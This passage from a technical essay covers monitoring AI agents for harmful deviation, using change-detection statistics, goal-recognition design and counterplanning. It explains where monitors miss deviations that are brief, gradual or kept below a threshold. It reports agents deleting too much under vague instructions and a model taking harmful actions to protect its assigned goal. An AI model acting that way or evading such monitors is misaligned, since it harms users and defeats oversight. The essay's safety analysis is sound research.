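| Customer support chats | 73% | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| Appointment booking | 84% | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.584 |
| Requests for donations | 59% | 0.701 | 0.675 | 0.757 |
| Agents using apps | 63% | 0.719 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| Agents doing household tasks in a text world | 69% | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.896 |

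α-STOP came first in all five. Baidya and colleagues report a gain of 3% to 42% over the best earlier methods for learning when to stop, but the plain threshold beat those methods too. Over the plain threshold, the gain was between 1% and 14%. A fixed level of confidence can evidently work quite well when delay has a small, steady cost, unlike in the kitchen, where one step decides everything.

The monitor is also faster and cheaper than GPT-5.2, one of the three frontier models. Each decision took the monitor 34 to 112 milliseconds and cost at most a few thousandths of a cent, while GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds and cost one to three cents.

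The second part of the monitor, which the team also tested by itself, shows most clearly why a monitor shouldn't be judged by accuracy alone. On appointment booking, its best accuracy was 0.811, slightly above the 0.797 of the combined prediction with the same kind of threshold. But it made its predictions when little of the conversation was left, and its hypervolume was 0.118, compared with 0.511 for the combined prediction.

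The objective has two features that would be awkward in a safety monitor. First, it penalizes every turn, even when nothing is wrong. On a harmless 20-turn run, the penalty for staying silent throughout is 1 − α, and the penalty for a false alarm on the first turn is α plus one turn's penalty. For any α below about 0.49, the false alarm has the lower penalty, even for an observer that knows the run is harmless. Most of the training used higher values, so this mainly affects the low values of α, which penalize delay most. Second, the objective assigns the same penalty to a false alarm and a missed failure, though the two are rarely equally bad when the failure is a stolen password.

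A more serious problem for an observer that has to prevent harm is that the objective doesn't mark the last step at which harm can still be prevented. If an agent makes an irreversible payment on turn 12, an alert on turn 13 scores only 0.01 less than one on turn 12 at the settings above. The theorem would still hold if the value of an alert fell sharply after the payment, because it allows that value to vary between situations. But the policy was trained with only a small penalty for lateness.

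## What if the agent changes course partway?

Every rule for waiting in the previous section depends on P, the probability that the agent is on a harmful course. In the examples, the agent's course was fixed from the first step, so the observer only had to find out which one it was. But an agent can also start on a harmless course and switch to a harmful one at a step the observer doesn't know. This happens when an AI agent obeys malicious instructions on a web page, or when its goal drifts.

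How the observer should treat old evidence depends on when the agent adopted the harmful goal. If the agent has wanted the harm all along, every step gives evidence of it, so the observer should add up the evidence from the whole prefix. If the agent has only just turned, most of the prefix reflects a goal it no longer has.

Suppose d lies 20 steps east of the starting point and u lies 20 steps west. An agent walks ten steps east, then turns and heads for u. Goal mirroring, which compares an ideal plan with the agent's actual course, gives u a score of 20/40, or 0.5, from the turn on. The score for d starts at 1 and falls with each step west, but it doesn't drop below 0.5 until the agent has passed its starting point. The ten steps east were good evidence of the agent's goal at the time, but they delay recognition of the new goal by ten steps.

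The same thing happens with evidence about behaviour. Suppose that a benign AI agent opens a sensitive file in 5% of its steps and a deviating one in 30%. The evidence from a step is its log-likelihood ratio ℓ, the logarithm of how much more probable the step is for a deviating agent:

- ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 1.79 if the agent opens a sensitive file
- ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ −0.31 if it does anything else.

If the agent has been deviating from the start, it typically opens six sensitive files in 20 steps. The total is then about 6.5, which turns even odds into 650 to 1. But a benign agent that opens five sensitive files in its first 100 steps has a total of about −20. If it then deviates, the total rises by 0.32 per step on average, so it takes about 62 steps to get back to zero.

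### Allowing for a change

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys its main methods, which are all designed to raise an alarm soon after a change while limiting false alarms before it.

Shiryaev's method keeps a running probability *pₙ* that the agent has deviated by step *n*. It assumes that an agent still on course deviates at the next step with a fixed probability ρ. The observer first allows for that possibility:

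*p̃ₙ* = *pₙ* + (1 − *pₙ*)ρ.

It then applies Bayes' rule to what the agent does next:

*pₙ*₊₁ = *p̃ₙr* / (*p̃ₙr* + 1 − *p̃ₙ*),

where *r* = e^ℓ is 6 for a sensitive file and about 0.74 for anything else.

With ρ = 0.01, the probability settles at about 2.8% during a long run without sensitive files. It can't fall further because the agent might have just turned. Three sensitive files in a row then raise it to 19%, 60% and 90%. An observer that had simply added up the evidence from the earlier 100 steps would need 12 sensitive files in a row to get back to even odds. If the assumptions hold, raising the alarm once *pₙ* passes a suitable threshold gives the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm.

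Nobody may know ρ for a new AI agent. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does without it. The observer adds up the log-likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

*Wₙ* = max(0, *Wₙ*₋₁ + ℓ*ₙ*), with *W*₀ = 0.

The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. Resetting discards the credit the agent built up while benign. *Wₙ* is the largest total the observer could get by starting the count at any step so far, or zero if every such total is negative. The starting step that gives this total is the observer's best estimate of when the agent turned.

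### How long does detection take?

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones. Let A be the average number of steps between false alarms, and let *f*₀ and *f*₁ be the benign and deviating behaviours. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

ln A / D(*f*₁‖*f*₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the agent has deviated. Xie and colleagues give this as a lower limit for any method, and CUSUM attains it as false alarms become ever rarer. For the sensitive files,

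D = 0.30 × 1.79 + 0.70 × (−0.31) ≈ 0.32.

If the observer can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the delay is therefore ln 1,000 / 0.32 ≈ 21 steps.

The formula is only an approximation, and here it is too pessimistic. The example is small enough for an exact calculation, which gives the following results for an agent that deviates when *W* is zero:

| CUSUM threshold | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect a deviation | Deviations detected within six steps |
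|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any sensitive file) | 20 | 3.3 | 88% |
| 2 (two sensitive files at most six steps apart) | 95 | 7.1 | 58% |
| 4.6 | about 1,000 | about 14 | 22% |

The formula is better at predicting how the delay grows. Making false alarms ten times rarer should add ln 10 / 0.32 ≈ 7 steps, which is about the difference between the last two rows. Because this growth is logarithmic, an observer with plenty of time can make false alarms much rarer with a modest increase in delay.

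### Harm six steps away

When an observer has six steps to prevent harm, an alarm on the seventh is too late, so a short average delay is of little use. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues that safety-critical systems should instead maximize the probability of detection within a fixed window. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) derive the best rule for this when the observer knows how the agent behaves before and after the change. The rule combines the evidence for every change that could have begun within the window and ignores anything older.

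In the sensitive-file example, even the best rule misses most deviations within a six-step window. If the observer allows one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm in six steps is at most about 0.6%. The most powerful test of six steps within that limit raises the alarm at three or more sensitive files, and at two files about one time in eight. It detects 30% of deviations, so no rule can do better than that on average. If the observer had to catch the deviation at its first step, the best it could do would be to raise the alarm at one sensitive file in 50, chosen at random, which would catch 0.6% of deviations.

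The observer could accept more false alarms, as in the first two rows of the table, and this may well be the better choice under the expected-cost rule if the harm is severe. It could also look for a more revealing sign. The deviating agent would have to open a sensitive file in about 60% of its steps for the formula to give a delay of six steps at the original false alarm rate.

If neither is possible, preventing harm six steps away requires both statistics and a safeguard that works without accumulating evidence, such as checking whether the proposed action produces u or requiring approval for the last preventable step. The statistics can still help the observer decide when to look more closely.

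### When the steps are not independent

The calculations assume that each step is independent of the others, given the agent's current behaviour, but real work comes in bursts. Suppose the benign agent still opens sensitive files in 5% of its steps, but always three in a row, because it compares three payroll records at a time. Each group adds at least 5.4 to *W*, which is above the alarm threshold of 4.6, so the observer gets a false alarm every 60 steps instead of every 1,000.

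CUSUM can handle this if the observer replaces each probability with one that takes into account everything the agent has done so far. The second and third payroll records would then add almost no evidence, because a benign agent that has opened one nearly always opens the other two. Xie and colleagues report that the logarithmic law still holds under suitable conditions, with D replaced by the long-run average of the new ratios. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the same approach for monitoring language models. The observer then needs to predict well what a benign agent and a deviating agent would each do next in any situation, which is much harder than obtaining two percentages.

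### When the behaviours are unknown

CUSUM works because *W* tends to fall while the agent is benign and rise after it turns harmful. In the sensitive-file example, *W* tends to rise once the agent uses sensitive files in more than about 15% of its steps. If an honest task needs them in 15% of its steps, a threshold of 4.6 gives a false alarm roughly every 50 steps. A deviating agent that stays well below 15% will usually go unnoticed for a long time.

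When the observer does not know what the deviating behaviour would be, it can consider many candidates at once. The *generalized likelihood ratio* method scores the prefix against the candidate that fits it best. A *mixture* method takes a weighted average over all the candidates. With either method, the observer usually cannot compute the new score from the previous score alone, so it has to re-examine earlier steps, often within a limited window. Both methods work only if the observer can describe the possible deviations.

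Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trains a small program on healthy runs to predict the next step's output and other measurements, then uses CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. This method needs no description of the deviations, but its alarm depends heavily on what counts as healthy. When a monitor calibrated on one small language model was moved to another, with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model.

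Dubey also found that many failed runs end too soon for the monitor to detect the failure. In a collection of 771 failed runs from another research team, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and only 6.9% lasted nine or more steps after that point. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the monitor detected about half of the failures in runs that lasted nine or more further steps and none in those that lasted three or fewer. These were failed tasks and need not have harmed anyone, but if harmful deviations are as short, most will end before CUSUM can detect them.

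A detector that learns normal behaviour from an agent's early turns may have no benign period to learn from. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three older language models had to keep track of budgets, stock levels and similar records over 100 turns. Accuracy was about 0.6 in the first five turns and about 0.1 after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. The decline began at the first turn, so the detector would have included the failure in its baseline.

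The signs an observer could see without knowing the right answers didn't help. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated replies to the same question became slightly more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.94 to 0.98, so it was consistently wrong. In simulations where the observer did know the right answers and accuracy started at 0.8, the detectors needed a sudden drop of about 0.5 to catch 80% of changes within 33 turns of a single conversation. Pooling 18 conversations reduced the required drop to about 0.1. Pooling helps a company running many copies of an agent, if they all change at the same point, but not an observer with only one agent to stop.

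### Interventions that speed up detection

So far the observer has only watched, but its own actions can affect D. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that detection speed in a controlled system depends on the controller's actions. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for choosing interventions based on this dependence.

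Their system is a network of variables in which some affect others, and the change alters the strength of one effect. Suppose the effect of variable *j* on variable *k* changes by Δ. If the observer sets *j* to a value *c*, and σ is the random variation in *k*, the divergence per step is

D = (Δ*c*/σ)² / 2.

Doubling *c* makes D four times as large and cuts the delay to about a quarter.

Intervening in the wrong place can hide the change completely. If the observer fixes the value of *k*, then *j* no longer affects it, and the data look the same before and after the change. Similarly, if an observer locked every sensitive file and kept no record of attempts to open them, neither benign nor deviating agents would open any, so the observer couldn't tell them apart.

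The observer doesn't know in advance which effect will change, so Xu and Zhang's method usually intervenes where it estimates the greatest divergence. At scheduled steps, it instead picks a variable at random to keep its estimates up to date. They prove that the average delay approaches the best possible for this kind of intervention as false alarms become rare.

The proof assumes linear effects, a known network, known benign behaviour and a change in a single effect. An agent working through a browser and a file system meets none of these conditions, so the result is more useful as evidence that interventions can reveal a deviation than as a method for detecting one in AI agents.

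### How do AI agents come to do harm?

Change detection also assumes that a change occurs. In two 2026 studies, AI agents went from an ordinary task to a harmful action, but neither study fits the model neatly.

Jones and colleagues built their tests of computer-use agents from 66 ordinary computer tasks. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible accident and a slightly reworded instruction that might lead to it, which gave 361 starting scenarios. Another model then watched the agent's attempts and reworded the instruction up to ten times, while automatic checks rejected wordings that were unrealistic or asked for the harm. The table shows how often this search found harmful behaviour when GPT-5 did the rewording.

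| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

(The rows are not a fair ranking. For Haiku and Operator, the team kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Opus attempted a random sample of 120 scenarios.)

An automatic judge produced these figures. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful verdicts they checked, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. Other agents showed the same weakness. When the team gave 117 human-checked instructions to seven other agents, with three attempts each, between 35% and 54% of the instructions led to harm at least once.

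Most of these cases don't look like a change of course. Typically, the agent took a vague request to clean up as permission to delete too much. The password-login case was also a misreading. If the agent misreads the instruction from the start, its plan is unsafe from the first step, even though its aim is benign. It may then work the same way throughout, so there would be no change for CUSUM to detect. This is an interpretation, because the main results count harmful runs without recording the step at which each one went wrong.

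Goal drift better fits the idea of a benign beginning, but the change may be gradual. *Technical Report* (2025) measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and linked it to a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. If an agent's use of sensitive files rose gradually from 5% to 30%, the CUSUM total would not tend to rise until the rate had passed about 15%. An agent that inherits a drifted predecessor's history, as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues, may have no benign period of its own, so an observer should carry the CUSUM total over from the predecessor instead of restarting at zero.

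A sudden decision is easier to see in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026). The researchers paired 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, could keep its goal only by doing harm. In one experiment, the model first answered with a single token that stood for either the harm or refusal, and then had to choose a matching action. When the researchers inserted the harmful answer themselves, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% when they inserted the refusal.

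The change appears to happen at one moment because the experiment required the model to choose and then act immediately. Jaipersaud and Creager also placed 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model could take several steps before acting. They ran each version 1,880 times.

| What the model had to work out | Runs ending in harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option | 45.3% |
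| Which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| The facts as well, by searching the mailbox | 2.8% |

In the last row, 84% of runs ended with the model neither doing the harm nor refusing to, so the low rate is not reassuring. Of the remaining runs, roughly one in six was harmful. A more capable model might find the relevant messages more often, and these results can't show what it would then do.

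In the mailbox scenario, the assigned goal stays the same throughout, but the model's knowledge of what the goal requires changes. Before that change, it reads messages like any other assistant. The harmful action is a single tool call that ends the run, so even if the change is sudden, that action may be the only step an observer sees after it.

An observer that can read the same messages could use them as a warning. Shiryaev's method allows ρ to vary between steps, so the observer could raise ρ when the agent learns that its goal is under threat. Setting ρ to 0.25 for that step, close to the 25.4% in the table, raises the probability of deviation in the sensitive-file example from 2.8% to 27% before the agent has done anything unusual. If the agent then opens one sensitive file, the probability reaches 69%, compared with 19% if ρ had stayed at 0.01.

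## Can the observer make harmful plans show themselves or fail?

If a harmless plan and a harmful one begin with the same ten steps, no recognizer can tell them apart before the eleventh. An observer with some control over the environment can change it before any agent arrives so that the plans diverge sooner. Once the agent starts, the observer can also ask it questions, look for evidence elsewhere or remove something the harmful plan needs.

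### Making plans part early

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to change an environment so that agents reveal their goals as early as possible. In their example, an airport can put up barriers to direct passengers so that it becomes clear early whether they are heading for a domestic or an international flight.

They call a prefix *non-distinctive* if it begins an optimal plan for at least two of the possible goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd) of the environment is the length of the longest such prefix:

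wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive prefixes π.

Despite the name, a low value is good. An agent that plans optimally can take at most wcd steps without giving its goal away.

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives an example on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and is going to either the top left or the top right corner. Both are six moves away, four up and two sideways. An agent that goes up first can take four steps before it has to turn left or right, so the wcd is 4. Removing one move, the step up from the starting cell, forces the agent to step left or right first, which immediately reveals its goal. The wcd falls to 0, and both corners are still six moves away.

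The wcd measures only the worst case. If agents choose at random among the 15 shortest routes to their corner, one in 15 takes all four steps up first, and agents take an average of 1.3 steps up before turning.

Keren and colleagues find the wcd without listing every optimal plan. They have a planner move two imaginary agents that start together but have different goals. The planner minimizes their total number of moves, minus a small discount, ε, for each step they take together, so the best joint plan keeps them together as long as possible. The discount must be too small to make a detour worthwhile. Since a detour adds at least one move, ε × wcd must be less than 1. In the grid, the two agents need 12 moves between them, and with ε = 0.1, four shared steps reduce the total to 11.6. If there are more than two goals, the program does this for every pair and takes the largest wcd.

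Keren and colleagues also require that a redesign not lengthen the shortest plan for any listed goal. If several redesigns achieve the lowest wcd, they choose one that removes the fewest actions. These rules limit the burden on benign agents but don't eliminate it. In the grid, ten of the 15 shortest routes to each corner begin with the removed step. An agent with an unlisted goal, such as the middle of the top row, now needs six steps instead of four.

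Often no permitted change helps. In tests on four planning domains, removing actions lowered the wcd in 47% of problems on a grid with locked cells, 21% on an open grid, 14% in a delivery domain and 9% in the blocks domain. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo's newer program first lists the optimal plans, then considers removing only actions that occur in them. It was roughly 40 to 110 times faster than the 2014 method on problems both could improve, but within its 15-minute limit it improved only about 16% of problems on measures of this kind.

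### Redesign against accidents

The rule about costs makes little sense when one of the "goals" is an accident, such as falling into the pit, because nobody needs the pit to remain easy to reach. On the grid with the pit, where every shortest route to Y3 begins a shortest route to Z3, the wcd is 4. Closing the moves from X3 and Y2 into Y3 prevents the fall and leaves four shortest routes to Z3. Goal recognition design is more useful when the observer can't block access to u because honest agents need the same actions.

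A bank could apply the idea to phishing by never asking customers to log in through a link in an email. No genuine plan would then include following such a link to a login page, so the observer could intervene when the customer clicks the link instead of waiting until they reach the password box.

Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo also redesign environments to keep agents away from risky states, whether or not anyone recognizes the agents' goals. Suppose the top right corner of their grid is dangerous and the agent is going to the top left. Removing two moves forces the agent along the bottom and left edges. Its route is still six moves long, but its average distance from the danger rises from 5 steps to about 6.1.

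### Does redesign work on people?

People often don't take the shortest route. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren and colleagues extended worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) to agents that stray from optimal plans, either deliberately or naively. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) learned from recorded behaviour. They had 200 online workers play navigation games on six-by-six grids. A model based on shortest routes correctly predicted 71% of the moves made by a held-out group of workers, while a neural network trained on the other workers' moves predicted 84%.

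A second network learned to estimate the wcd of a grid, so the program didn't have to solve new planning problems for every possible change. On 13-by-13 grids, the 2014 method could not finish any case within an hour.

Kasumba and colleagues then redesigned 30 small grids and recruited another 200 workers. Each worker saw either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. People with different goals shared the fewest moves on the redesigns based on learned behaviour. These redesigns also made it easiest for a recognizer to infer a person's goal from the first part of their walk.

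This is good evidence that redesign can work on people, but the changes were drastic. The program could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 cells, and its budget didn't limit the length of the routes, so some people may have had to walk farther.

Instead of removing actions, the observer can place sensors, which leaves every route open. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* considers this approach for an observer that sees only some of the agent's actions. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren let the observer make its changes while the agent is already moving, so benign agents who came earlier are unaffected.

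### Asking the agent

A question burdens only the agent who has to answer it. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2016) studies questions in a virtual chemistry laboratory, where students work out which of four substances react. A student who mixes A with B may be testing the substances in pairs or about to put all four in one flask. Students also make mistakes and try things out. After seven actions, the program had an average of 11,759 possible explanations for what a student was doing.

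The program asks whether a plan is part of what the student intends. If the answer is no, it discards every explanation that contains the plan or a more detailed version of it. If the answer is yes, it keeps the explanations containing a plan that could still turn out to be the same as the one it asked about. It chooses the question that should leave the least uncertainty, measured by entropy.

On average, it needed 18.3 questions, compared with 27.8 when it chose them at random. This is fairly close to the minimum of about 13.5 yes-or-no answers needed to distinguish 11,759 equally likely explanations. The test used 35 recorded sessions in which experts had labelled the true plan, so it didn't measure how well a busy student would answer.

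Few students would put up with 18 questions after seven actions, but an observer that wants to prevent harm doesn't need to know the whole plan. When the walker reaches Y2, the observer can ask one question to find out whether they are about to go up into the pit or right to Z2. The question has to be about the route, because the answer to "Where are you going?" is Z3 in both cases. Similarly, asking the phishing victim whether the page belongs to their bank is of little use, because they think it does, but asking how they got there might help.

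### When is a question cheaper than a block?

Suppose that blocking a harmless action costs *b*, asking costs *k* and the harm costs *f*. As before, P is the probability that the agent is on a harmful course. Let *s* be the chance that the answer exposes a harmful plan in time for the observer to block it. If blocking a harmful action costs nothing and harmless agents always clear themselves, the expected costs are:

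- P*f* for letting the action through
- (1 − P)*b* for blocking it
- *k* + P(1 − *s*)*f* for asking first.

The table shows when asking leads to the smallest loss of the three options, if we count a question as a loss of 1, a needless block as 10 and the harm as 100.

| Chance that the answer exposes a harmful plan (*s*) | Asking is cheapest when P is |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | between 0.011 and 0.60 |
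| 0.5 | between 0.02 and 0.15 |
| 0.1 | never |

Asking a question therefore works best when blocking would disrupt valuable work and the agent is able and willing to give a useful answer. An opponent will probably lie, which makes *s* small. A lie can also do lasting damage in Mirsky and colleagues' method, because the program never restores an explanation it has discarded.

### Looking for evidence elsewhere

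The observer can also gather evidence without the agent's cooperation. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) lets the observer act and uses a planner to choose its actions. In the paper's example, an attacker is trying to leave a city by plane, train or bus, and the police have a drone. Every route to the airport passes the library, but no optimal route to either station does. The police send the drone to the library, and if they see the attacker there, the airport is the only possible destination left.

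The program extracts the landmarks of each possible goal and picks one shared by the fewest goals. The planner then works out how the observer can reach a place where it can check that landmark, and the result goes to an ordinary goal recognizer.

Across seven domains, the active observer identified the right goal with 52% to 90% of the agent's actions still to come, compared with 38% to 85% for a passive observer. The gain ranged from about 5 to 22 percentage points. The simulation didn't count the time needed to carry out the observer's plan, so the drone in effect arrived immediately, and a real observer would gain less and sometimes nothing.

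An observer can also learn from a monitor that detects nothing. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes an observer that can place one monitor on a map with two possible goals. Suppose that 80% of agents heading for the green goal pass the monitor, but only 10% of those heading for the purple goal do. With equal priors, a detection makes green eight times as likely as purple. If the agent has had time to pass the monitor and there is no detection, purple is 4.5 times as likely as green.

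Shvo and McIlraith normally forbid the observer to change any fact that is a landmark of a possible goal. When they lifted this restriction and added more disruptive actions, such as changing locks, shutting down servers and breaking vehicles, the planner ruled out goals by making them impossible. This is a sensible way to stop an opponent, though it would be a bad way to find out what a benign agent wants.

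### Getting there first

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (2018), use landmarks to choose where to stop an opponent. Their observer has to make one of the opponent's landmarks impossible before the opponent reaches it. Their program works as follows:

1. Infer the opponent's most likely goal from the prefix.
2. Find the landmarks that the opponent still has to reach, and keep those that the observer can deny.
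3. For each one, compare the shortest plan by which the opponent reaches it with the shortest plan by which the observer denies it.
4. Choose the earliest landmark that the observer can deny in time.

Suppose the police see the fugitive at L1 and infer that the fugitive is heading to the airport, which means passing L2 and then L3. The police can set up only one checkpoint. It is too late to set it up at L1, so they choose L2.

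The table shows how many of the ten opponents in each row the observer stopped, depending on how much of the plan it had seen before acting.

| Domain | 10% seen | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fugitive, 4 possible destinations | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Fugitive, 10 possible destinations | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Package delivery | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
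| Blocks | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid with locked cells | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last four rows, the observer did best after seeing 30% or 50% of the plan. By 70%, it usually knew more about the goal but had fewer landmarks left to deny. The grid was the hardest domain, probably because the observer had to travel. The observer's plans averaged 4.5 actions in the grid, while one action was enough in every other domain.

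The observer can start moving before the opponent's goal is clear. In *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022) send the observer towards a *centroid*, a state with the lowest average cost of reaching the opponent's possible goals. In a version of the police example, the patrol car heads west whatever the fugitive does first, because that brings it closer to the stations on average. Moving early stopped more opponents than waiting did.

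An average can still leave one station unguarded. If two stations are side by side and a third is across town, the centroid is closer to the pair. The observer can give the third station more weight, but must then decide how much.

*Anticipatory Counterplanning* also corrects the 2018 rule for choosing landmarks. The older rule excludes any landmark that is already true, since the opponent needs no steps to reach it. In the phishing case, link-leads-to-fake-page is true from the start, but the observer could still have the fake page taken down before the person clicks. The newer rule includes this option because it covers any landmark the observer can remove before the opponent stops needing it.

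### Steering an attacker into a trap

*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a defender that lets the attacker carry on but tries to control where it ends up. In its example, a thief looking for a diamond in a showroom believes that the automatic doors open at random. In fact, a hidden defender chooses which door opens and tries to lead the thief into a room that serves as a trap. Computer security uses decoy systems called honeypots in a similar way, but network designers usually set them up in advance.

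The defender computes its choices with a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose results are partly up to chance. The model has these parts:

- The state consists of the attacker's position, the action it is attempting and the number of steps left in the defender's budget.
- At each step, the defender either leaves the result to chance or picks one of the action's possible outcomes.
- The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. A trap ends the episode with no further loss. If the budget runs out first, the model assumes that the attacker does as well as it can from then on.

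The defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker will do, so it assumes that the attacker takes action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to e^(κQ(*s*, *a*)). Q is the value the attacker expects from the action, and κ is how consistently the attacker picks the best one. The thief will therefore usually head for the diamond but may go elsewhere.

In simulations on two kinds of navigation grid, the defender reduced the attacker's expected gain from 0.78–0.94 to 0.24–0.48, excluding cases where the attacker couldn't reach its goal anyway. In two other domains, it reduced the gain to zero whenever the planner finished, but on the largest grids in one of them, the planner ran out of time after 30 minutes. The attackers expected their moves to go wrong half the time, which made the defender's interference much easier to hide. It would be harder to hide in a more predictable environment.

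### Will the attacker notice?

The budget is supposed to run out before the attacker becomes suspicious. In the model, the attacker initially gives equal weight to two explanations, its own understanding of the showroom and the possibility that every action is equally likely to lead to any state. The budget is the length of the shortest possible run of events that the second explanation fits better than the first.

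This test misses the suspicious case that Cates and colleagues warn about, in which the same door keeps opening. Suppose there are 12 rooms, and the thief expects each of three doors to open with probability ⅓. The second explanation gives each result a probability of only 1/12. Each time one of those three doors opens, the thief's original belief looks better, even if it is always the same door.

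A real thief might consider a third explanation, such as the system always opening door D3. Even if they gave this a prior probability of only 1% and split the rest equally between the other two, four openings of D3 in a row would make it more likely than their original belief. The defender could then safely open D3 only three times in a row, while the experiments allowed a budget of up to 15 steps. So the published budget is not a safe limit against a thief who can imagine that somebody is controlling the doors.

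### When the opponent can see the block

Many goal recognizers assume that the agent ignores the observer. *WoRD* (2026) uses worst-case distinctiveness to explain why plans for different goals can look alike for a long time, but it assumes that the agent would act the same way if nobody were watching. Cates and colleagues make a similar assumption, so they need only a decision process rather than a game. The 2018 counterplanning method also assumes that the opponent sticks to its plan.

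If the opponent can see a block and change its plan, a *leader-follower* or Stackelberg model is more suitable. The defender moves first by choosing a measure *x*. The attacker sees *x* and picks its best response, *r*(*x*). The defender should therefore choose the *x* that minimizes

cost(*x*) + harm(*x*, *r*(*x*)).

For example, suppose an attacker can take 10 units by one route or 8 by another, and the defender can block only one. Blocking the 10-unit route saves only 2 units rather than 10, because the attacker will switch to the other route and take 8.

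The timing of the block also matters. Suppose now that the two routes split at the start and have six steps each. Each step subtracts 1 from the attacker's payoff, and success on either route adds 10. If the defender visibly blocks the first route before the attacker sets out, the attacker takes the other and still gains 4. If the block appears after five steps, the attacker would have to go back five steps and take six more. It would lose 11 to gain 10, so it gives up. The later block is better here, provided the defender can still make it in time.

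Blocking an agent early reveals which actions the observer is watching. A strategic agent may also keep its aim ambiguous for as long as it can. Redesigning the environment can limit this by reducing worst-case distinctiveness, which is the longest an agent can stay ambiguous without taking a detour.

*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) uses a leader-follower model in which the leader sets incentives that make different kinds of follower behave differently. The leader doesn't have to block anything to do this. Similarly, a teacher can design an exam that separates students by ability.

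### Who bears the cost?

Redesign affects every benign agent who uses the environment. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is on a harmful course and would do 100 units of harm, on a scale where the burden of a warning is 1 unit. Preventing all of that harm saves 0.1 units per agent, so redesign is worthwhile only if it burdens each benign agent by less than about 0.1 units, a tenth as much as a warning. A barrier that delays nobody may meet this condition, but one that sends every passenger the long way round probably won't. An advantage of redesign is that it still works when everybody knows about it.

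Entrapment doesn't place this burden on everyone, but it works only while the defender stays unnoticed. A thief who discovers that somebody controls the doors can leave or warn others, and the defender loses its advantage over them too. Cates and colleagues' model also includes no benign visitors. The defender would try to trap even a customer who wandered into the showroom, so it needs good evidence of an attack before it starts choosing doors.

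## What happens when the watched agent is a person?

People are hard to predict with a planner because they wander, backtrack and skip steps. They can also ignore the observer or switch it off. But people have some caution, and an observer that could rely on that caution would need to intervene less often.

### How far can an observer rely on a person's caution?

Weerawardhana tested this with 61 university students, none of them studying computer science, on a simulated Windows desktop. The students thought the study was about setting up a second-hand computer. They had to install antivirus software, read messages on a copy of Twitter and deal with some email. One of the three Twitter messages was a phishing attempt from an account called @iwitter. Its link led to a login page with the wrong logo, the wrong colours and no padlock.

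More students followed the phishing link (75.4%) than either of the two safe links (59.0% and 57.4%). Weerawardhana reports that 68.3% submitted a password, but does not say whether this is a share of all the students or only of those who followed the link. Either way, most of those who followed the link gave up a password. In the email task, all but one of the people who followed a phishing link typed in their login details.

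Afterwards, the students rated their ability to identify suspicious Twitter messages at 4.1 out of 5 on average. Those who had followed the phishing link gave themselves 4.3 and the others 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By then, anyone who had typed a password into the fake page had seen a message that their information was compromised. When asked how to recognize a harmful email, 87% of the students picked an unfamiliar address and 84% picked unsafe links.

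The study probably overstates how often people fall for phishing. The accounts belonged to invented characters, so the students had nothing to lose, and the instructions encouraged them to act on the messages. Only about 15 students left the Twitter link alone, too few to rule out a modest relationship between confidence and caution. Still, the students' confidence did not protect them, so an observer should not lower its estimate of the danger because someone says they know what they are doing.

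### Predicting a bad move from earlier ones

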